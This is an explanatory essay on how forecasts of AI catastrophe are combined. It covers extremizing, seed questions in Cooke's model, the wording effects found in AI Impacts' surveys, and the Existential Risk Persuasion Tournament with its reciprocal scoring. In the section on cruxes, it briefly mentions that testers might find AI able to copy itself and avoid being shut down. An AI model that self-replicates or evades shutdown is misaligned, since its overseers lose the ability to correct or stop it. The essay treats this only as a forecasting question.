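Suppose half of all tunnels open on time, and two engineers each have a private clue that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. An engineer with a favorable clue says 80%, one with an unfavorable clue says 20%, and both are well calibrated. When both say 80%, the tunnel has a 94% chance of opening on time, although the average of their forecasts is only 80%. The probability of two favorable clues is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a tunnel that will open on time and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for one that won't, so the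 odds of it opening on time are 16 to 1.

Extremizing fixes this exactly. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1. With more engineers and more private clues, the odds would have to be raised to a higher power.

Now suppose both engineers looked at the same clue. They again say 80%, but they have only one piece of evidence between them, so 80% is correct and extremizing to 94% would make the forecast badly overconfident. An organiser can't tell the two cases apart from the answers alone. The organiser can estimate a suitable power from questions that have already resolved, but that power will suit a new question only if the experts share about as much evidence on it. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and see the same results, so strongly extremizing their forecasts is hard to justify.

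Extremizing can also move a small probability in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they raise the probability to about 22%. Extremizing by squaring the odds of the 5% average instead gives 0.3%, because it moves the forecast away from 50%, while the evidence moved it away from 1%. An organiser who wants to extremize a risk estimate therefore needs to know where the experts started, and experts on AI catastrophe have no agreed starting point.

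### What weights cannot correct

Suppose each expert's estimate is the truth, plus a shared error c, plus an individual error e. With weights w that add up to 1:

weighted average = truth + c + (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ)

Giving more weight to experts with small individual errors can shrink the part in brackets. It doesn't change c, so no set of weights could correct the error from the faulty survey, which made all five engineers' dates six years too early.

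Seed questions can reveal a shared error if it also affects the experts' answers to them. If the whole panel is too optimistic about finished tunnels, everyone's calibration score will be low. The classical model doesn't correct the experts' answers for this optimism. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" partly because engineers wrongly assume that the model adjusts experts' judgments. The model instead gives the most weight to whoever scored least badly. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice when the whole panel scores very poorly.

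Weighting experts unequally also means that their separate mistakes cancel out less. Hanea and Nane illustrate the model with three experts weighted at 80%, 15% and 5%. If those experts were equally accurate and fully independent, these weights would reduce their effective number from 3 to 1.5.

### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Nobody can write a seed question about a past AI catastrophe, so an organiser has to use something nearby. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions on the same subject as the main question. They regard known facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For a panel on AI catastrophe, the options might look like this:

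| Subject | Answer not yet known | Answer known only to the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI | Next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud in a named official report | The result of an unpublished trial of how far AI helps novices in a laboratory |
| Other disasters | The number of people a named disease infects next year | The cost of a past industrial accident that few people remember |

All of these concern ordinary losses, and nobody has shown that accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run risks. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should take exactly the same form as the main ones, since skill at one kind of estimate may not transfer to another. This is a problem for questions about extinction, because the standard model requires experts to estimate quantities and the answer to an extinction question is a single probability. Cooke proposed a version for discrete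 outcomes, but it needs many more seed questions and few people have used it.

An organiser could instead ask for a quantity, such as the number of deaths AI will cause by 2040. But the highest number the expert gives is the 95% quantile, and most estimates put catastrophe beyond it. An expert who gives a billion deaths a 4% chance and one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance could state the same quantiles and receive the same score. The calibration score therefore doesn't measure how well experts assign probabilities beyond the 95% quantile, which is the part of the distribution that matters most here.

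Questions about AI progress are much easier to find. Sarma and colleagues propose regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with the results used in "credibility weights" for longer forecasts. They cite an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks, including a mathematics test called MATH. In the first year, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, so weights could have done little to correct this. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Weights based on these results would have favoured the researchers, at least for questions about benchmarks.

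Answers to benchmark questions also tend to be correlated, since one unexpected advance can raise scores on many tests at once. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that this can distort the model's calibration score, a p-value that assumes the seed questions are independent. If the questions share a cause, a single surprise can push many answers into the same interval and give a well-calibrated expert a very low score. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on the standard score, when only 5% should have.

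Adding questions helps only up to a point, just as adding experts does. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then even a very long list is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven. Cooke originally recommended using eight to ten seed questions. Clemen thought the number should probably be above ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. A long list of benchmark questions might therefore not be enough to score anyone reliably. Mixing in questions on fraud, regulation, chip production and laboratory trials should help, because a single unexpected development is less likely to affect the answers to all of them.

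AI researchers have so far made limited use of such questions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) included calibration questions in a survey that 157 experts completed. Some of the answers were not yet available, so the analysis used a cruder test, flagging the 41 experts who had given a forecast of absolute certainty on any of these questions. It then added this flag as a variable in a statistical model of the experts' forecasts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines the IDEA procedure with simple calibration exercises to help specialists who aren't used to estimating probabilities. It also brings in superforecasters to question the specialists' reasoning.

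*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still lists calibration against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It adds that expert groups disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain. Full performance weights for AI catastrophe may therefore remain unattainable. However, the 2019 survey's test required almost no extra work and no known outcomes, and it flagged a quarter of the experts for claiming to be certain about the future of AI.

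## One-off surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures for what AI researchers expect come from surveys in which each researcher fills in a questionnaire alone and the organiser combines the answers without weighting them. These surveys have no seed questions and no second round.

In a survey from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower rate while 39% chose a faster one. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but the two surveys' questions are too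 different to measure any change.

The main source of forecasts is still the survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had not posted any of them on its blog by May 2026, so the forecasts discussed here end with 2023.

### How the survey works

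In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. They received $50 or an equivalent reward for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The reward didn't depend on their answers, so they had no financial incentive to be accurate. They didn't see other respondents' answers and had no chance to revise their own.

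The main timeline question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks another random group about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what companies have adopted.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
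|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents answered privately, but the 2023 invitation linked to the 2016 and 2022 surveys, where they could see what earlier respondents had predicted. AI Impacts points out that these links don't draw attention to extinction. But the abstract of the 2016 paper was entirely about dates, so the links could have anchored answers to the timeline questions.

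AI has already reached at least one of these milestones much earlier than forecast. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The result came roughly two decades early, though an event can arrive before its 50% date without discrediting the forecast. About 250 researchers answered each task question, and they missed in the same direction even though they answered privately.

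Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise had a much earlier median date for HLMI, 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The exercise was open to volunteers and defined HLMI as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The difference between 2030 and 2047 therefore reflects different participants and a different definition, as well as two years of progress.

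### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks its timeline questions in two forms and assigns one to each respondent at random. Half of the respondents estimate in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

People with settled beliefs would give much the same forecast whichever of the two ways they were asked. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023, and they differ.

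| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The half of the researchers asked to name a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The other half, asked to name a probability, typically gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and pooled them, the first half's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second half's after 34 years, in 2057.

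Since AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, the two halves should have had the same beliefs on average. Each had more than 800 people, so chance can explain little of the gap between their answers. The rest comes from the form of the question, which introduces the same error for everyone who answers it. Whatever date the evidence supports, at least one half's answer is off by eight and a half years or more. Surveying another 20,000 people would not reduce that error.

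The cause is uncertain. The years in the question may act as anchors, with some people treating 40 years as the far end of a reasonable range. AI Impacts pools both halves to get 2047, which is a sensible compromise. But pooling removes the error only if the two forms of the question skew answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Every task or every occupation

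In the 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every job. The gap between the two forecasts exceeded 60 years in all three published waves, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. The wording differs slightly, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had also just predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make people think of obstacles that the words "every task"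 don't bring to mind, much as a high price makes people think of expensive cars.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about whether full automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted, but Sarma and colleagues, who study forecasts for a living, describe it as requiring economic deployment. A researcher with 16 minutes for the survey could misread it the same way.

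AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it. By this rough estimate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years if progress continued at the same pace. This is much closer to the date for tasks than to the date for occupations, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because one research area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

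### Questions about extinction

Every respondent estimated the chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts then asked each person one of three more specific questions, again chosen at random, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
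|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" effect | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high (10% against 5%), as it was in 2022. The difference is smaller than the medians suggest, because people favour round numbers and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The shares of respondents answering at least 10% differ by only four percentage points.

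Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5%. Respondents may have been thinking about the next century anyway, or may have paid little attention to the deadline.

AI Impacts regards the similar medians, which are at least 5% on every version of the question, as evidence that the result is robust. But researchers answer all four versions with a percentage, so comparing them can't reveal an error caused by using percentages.

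The Forecasting Research Institute tested how the way a question is asked affects estimates of extinction risk, using members of the public who had college degrees. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. That is 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million that it got when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The figures appear in a 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

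The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower number is what people believe. The lightning example may have lowered answers, and a percentage scale may have raised them, because anything below 1% is awkward to express.

AI Impacts doubts that this is a big problem for its survey. Grace argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That is reasonable, but the institute's participants gave 5% in one format and a minuscule chance in the other. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought more about AI's effects give similar or somewhat higher probabilities. If inexperience with small risks were inflating the answers, we might expect theirs to be lower. This is better evidence, although some people think a lot about AI risk because they are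 already worried.

AI researchers are more used to working with numbers than the public is and may be less sensitive to the format. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random quarter of its next respondents the "1 in X" version.

### From 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. AI Impacts had increased the number of venues from two to six, but researchers from the new venues gave almost the same date as the others. The change more likely came from news between the two surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI.

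Changing a forecast because of ChatGPT is a response to evidence, not herding. But the change suggests that the forecasts share a large error. If the 738 respondents in 2022 had made independent errors with no overall bias, their pooled date would have been close to correct, with little reason to move it by 13 years. So at least one of the 2022 and 2023 dates was probably far off.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, and their 50% dates moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Those dates were already nearer, so they had less room to move. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers base their HLMI forecasts more on a general impression of the field than on when they expect AI to gain particular abilities.

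### How three answers become one date

No respondent is asked for the year that appears in the headlines. Adamczewski describes how AI Impacts calculates it:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs. The curve gives a probability for every year.
3. It takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year.
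4. It reports the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

The shape of a gamma curve depends on only two numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski tried flexible curves that match every answer exactly. This corrected some badly distorted individual forecasts but barely changed the pooled result.

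Using the median instead of the mean makes more difference. Suppose five respondents give these probabilities for HLMI:

| Year | Five respondents' probabilities | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0%, 1%, 5%, 60%, 90% | 31% | 5% |
| By 2080 | 20%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 75% | 95% |

The median is lower than the mean in 2040 and higher in 2080. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data, so a forecast based on the median makes the arrival date of HLMI look more certain than one based on the mean. For full automation, many respondents gave a probability near zero for 2100 and many others gave one near 100%, so the mean can be a probability that hardly any of them believe.

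Other ways of pooling the answers fail. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, so the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. The geometric mean of odds also fails because, in almost any given year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

The next table shows how far the published forecast can move. Adamczewski's preferred version, in the last row, also uses the flexible curves.

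| Questions included | Pooling method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 presumably comes from including the answers about occupations. Adamczewski included them because AI Impacts gives both results equal prominence, but other people quote the earlier date far more often. With a single figure, people can't choose the date they prefer. However, if respondents saw tasks and occupations as different targets, 2073 isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two sets of answers is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

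His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He recommends reporting two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Going back to the same people

When a forecast changes between surveys, researchers may have changed their minds or different researchers may have answered. To address this, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents again in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave forecasts that could be compared with their earlier ones. Their pooled 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that researchers were already moving towards earlier dates.

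Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new group. They invited 2,652 conference authors and got usable forecasts from 296. The question was about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, which is an easier target than the one in the 2016 survey. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. With the same pooling method, the 50% date for the harder target in the 2016 survey was 2058.

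An easier target should be reached sooner. Researchers may have become more cautious by 2019, which would fit the answers of the 49. Or they may have had a rough date for "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the exact definition, just as the 100-year deadline had little effect on the extinction estimates.

The 2019 survey also produced a lower estimate of harm than AI Impacts' surveys, although the two teams surveyed similar researchers. Its median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in each published AI Impacts wave.

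### Who answers

Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so the results could be misleading if they differed from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A more representative group might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

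Critics more often suspect that people worried about AI risk were keener to answer. AI Impacts points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as everyone else, so people already worried about AI risk can't be the source of that figure.

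But this also means that the median answer among people who had barely thought about the question was the same as everyone else's. They had little to rely on except a general impression of the subject and a convenient round number, and thousands of researchers who have never met could easily have the same impression and choose the same number.

AI Impacts selects people by where they have published, not by reputation or personal connections, so its surveys reach far beyond the small community that regularly makes AI forecasts. A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey this large, and AI Impacts cites a similar survey, published in 2025, that got 4%. Because the questions stay nearly identical between surveys, researchers can see when opinion changes, as it did in 2023.

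We know about many of these wording effects only because AI Impacts randomised its questions and published the results. A panel that asks each question in only one way may have errors just as large and no way to detect them.

Grace argues that the forecasts are useful, without claiming that they are reliable. Even if the researchers' probabilities are wrong, the survey can show that many of them take the risk of human extinction seriously, which is enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

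## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-ups

AI Impacts' respondents spent about 16 minutes on their answers and never had to defend them. In the XPT, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people to argue with those who disagreed and write down their reasons. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes.

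### Four stages and two kinds of forecaster

The Forecasting Research Institute counts 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some of its posts swap the last two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80.) Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or general long-run risks. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, specified at least three hours of work a week for 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

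*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the early stages of the tournament, which had 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, describes the end of it in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Together they give this sequence:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in online teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
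3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions again and resubmitted their individual forecasts.
4. The merged teams wrote up their arguments and read what other teams had written, and members could make final revisions.

As in Delphi, participants first answered privately and still gave individual answers at the end. But they exchanged full arguments instead of a median and a few comments, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

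Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians. "Domain experts" here means the AI specialists. A catastrophe is defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
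| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 is only eight times as high. The 200-fold ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, since the institute's experiment with the public showed how much a question's format can change estimates of very small probabilities.

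Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and domain experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

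The same follow-up survey contains a striking inconsistency. The institute asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, without mentioning AI. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second answer should be at least as high as the first. Hadshar gives these medians:

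| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts of all kinds | 16% | 10% |
| 23 domain experts | 15% | 5% |

If everyone had answered consistently, none of the medians could have fallen. Presumably people pictured a route to rapid growth when they read "transformative AI", but thought of past growth rates, which have never come close to 15%, when they read the plain question. The participants had just spent months on the subject, yet the wording still affected them much as it affected AI Impacts' respondents.

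### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The organisers could score forecasts for 2030 and earlier against actual outcomes. They could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, and no one could be paid after an extinction. For the later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's median answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the simplest form of the method. An organiser randomly assigns top forecasters to separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. Within days, forecasters find out how well they did. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

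Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's median can encourage honest forecasting. Suppose you have never spoken to the other team, but you expect its members to study the question carefully. You don't know which mistakes they will make, so your best guess at their median is whatever you think a careful person would conclude, which is usually your own estimate. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gains by answering differently, which economists call an equilibrium.

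The method has other equilibria, though. Two teams could agree on a number in advance, or everyone could save effort by guessing 1% and expecting others to do the same. Karger and his co-authors accept that the method works only if the rules make such strategies impractical or unattractive. The XPT made collusion harder by comparing participants only with people they had not interacted with.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using information that the other team lacks. Engineer E, who had read the drilling log, expected the tunnel to open in 2032. Suppose an organiser pays E for matching the median of another team, which has read only the faulty survey and has a median of 2022. E earns most by answering 2022, even though the tunnel will open in 2030. The other team's median is roughly the truth plus any error its members share, and reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters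 for matching the error as well as the truth.

How much this affected the XPT depends on what the organisers scored, and accounts differ. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. E could then honestly answer 2032 to the first question and 2022 to the second without being penalised, but would not be rewarded if 2032 were right. McCluskey describes a score based on how closely a participant's forecast matched the median, which would penalise E for answering 2032. He thinks the scoring gave people "an incentive for groupthink" and may have discouraged them from using evidence that was hard to put into words or verify. But he also thinks the incentives were weak enough that people may have tried to be accurate instead, or stuck to their ideology.

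The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well. Karger and colleagues call the two measures highly correlated, at least in the short run. They propose treating reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for real accuracy, to be trusted only where they have been shown to work. The correlation may not extend to 2100, because nobody has had feedback on forecasts of extinction. On short-run questions, good forecasters have had years of feedback, so their median is usually close to the truth, and predicting it is nearly the same task as predicting the event.

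In the XPT, the people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk.

| Median for 2100 | Everyone in the group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, domain experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, these results favour the sceptics. But the top fifth of domain experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

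In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People commonly assume that others think as they do, which causes little error when their own views are typical. Since most participants gave low estimates, low estimators could have scored well at predicting others' views without any special insight into AI.

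### Months of argument and little movement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. According to McCluskey, domain experts and superforecasters ended up somewhat closer on AI risk, although the superforecasters had become more sceptical. The experts must therefore have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did.

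This is good evidence against strong herding between the two groups. People in the merged teams could see that others with impressive credentials gave answers several times higher or lower than their own. If they had mainly wanted to fit in, the gap should have closed.

Social pressure may still explain part of the experts' small move. McCluskey notes that superforecasters were more persistent and made up over 55% of the people answering most questions. On the question of extinction from AI, they outnumbered the domain experts by about three to one. He suspects that being outnumbered put mild pressure on the experts.

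Domain experts and sceptics did converge on one question, which asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost. During the discussions, the experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the sceptics' forecast. In 2023 McCluskey came across an estimate that a single forthcoming model would cost up to $150 million, and the question ran to 2030, so the experts seem to have replaced a better forecast with a worse one. However, very few of them may have answered. Only two domain experts answered a similar optional question on the amount of computing used, and in a group that small, one person's revision can change the median greatly.

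Karger and colleagues think participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

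Fatigue and slow discussion may also be part of the explanation. McCluskey found that discussion yielded little after the first two weeks, yet it went on for nearly three months and was spread over all 59 questions. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, said that people had lost energy by the time the two groups met. One waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by the time they arrived.

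Where people did engage, a single remark could have a large effect. McCluskey put the risk of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.01%. After someone mentioned alien invasion, which the organisers confirmed would count, he raised his estimate to 2%. His first estimate had little basis, since one overlooked possibility was enough to raise it 200-fold.

The failure to converge is also weak evidence about whether members of each group judged independently. Participants spent the second stage only with people of their own type, so each group could settle on a common view before it met the other. The two groups also had different backgrounds. According to a passage from the tournament report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. McCluskey found that many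 superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before.

The participants' first private forecasts could show whether each group's members converged during the tournament or already agreed when it began. Forecasts also reflected a general outlook, since people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease too. An expert who is too pessimistic in general would therefore overestimate all three risks.

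### Twenty-two people and one disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute studied the disagreement about AI much more intensively. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about one. People in effective altruism and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

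They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

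Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort are not good explanations for their disagreement. The worried experts and the sceptics also agreed that AI would become powerful. Both groups were about 90% confident that by 2100 it would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

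The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period. The institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The worried experts' median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong.

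The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

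Nobody should expect much more from one question because, as the institute points out, people who knew of a question that could settle a large disagreement would already disagree less. Its report gives an example of how much a useful question might change one person's estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two figures still average 25%.

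The two sides also differed on what evidence would change their minds. Results in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would most sway worried experts, while the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power would most sway sceptics. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which dominate public debate, would do little to change either side's views.

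This reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. If either starting point is wrong, averaging the forecasts of the 11 people on that side won't correct the error.

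Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly treat a colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though it can't rule out deference for social reasons. Either way, the members of each group expect to change their views together, which will make their later estimates less independent.

### The first 38 answers

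By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The total counts separately the several dates or quantities that many of the 59 original questions asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. The benchmarks were MATH, a mathematics test; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

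| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

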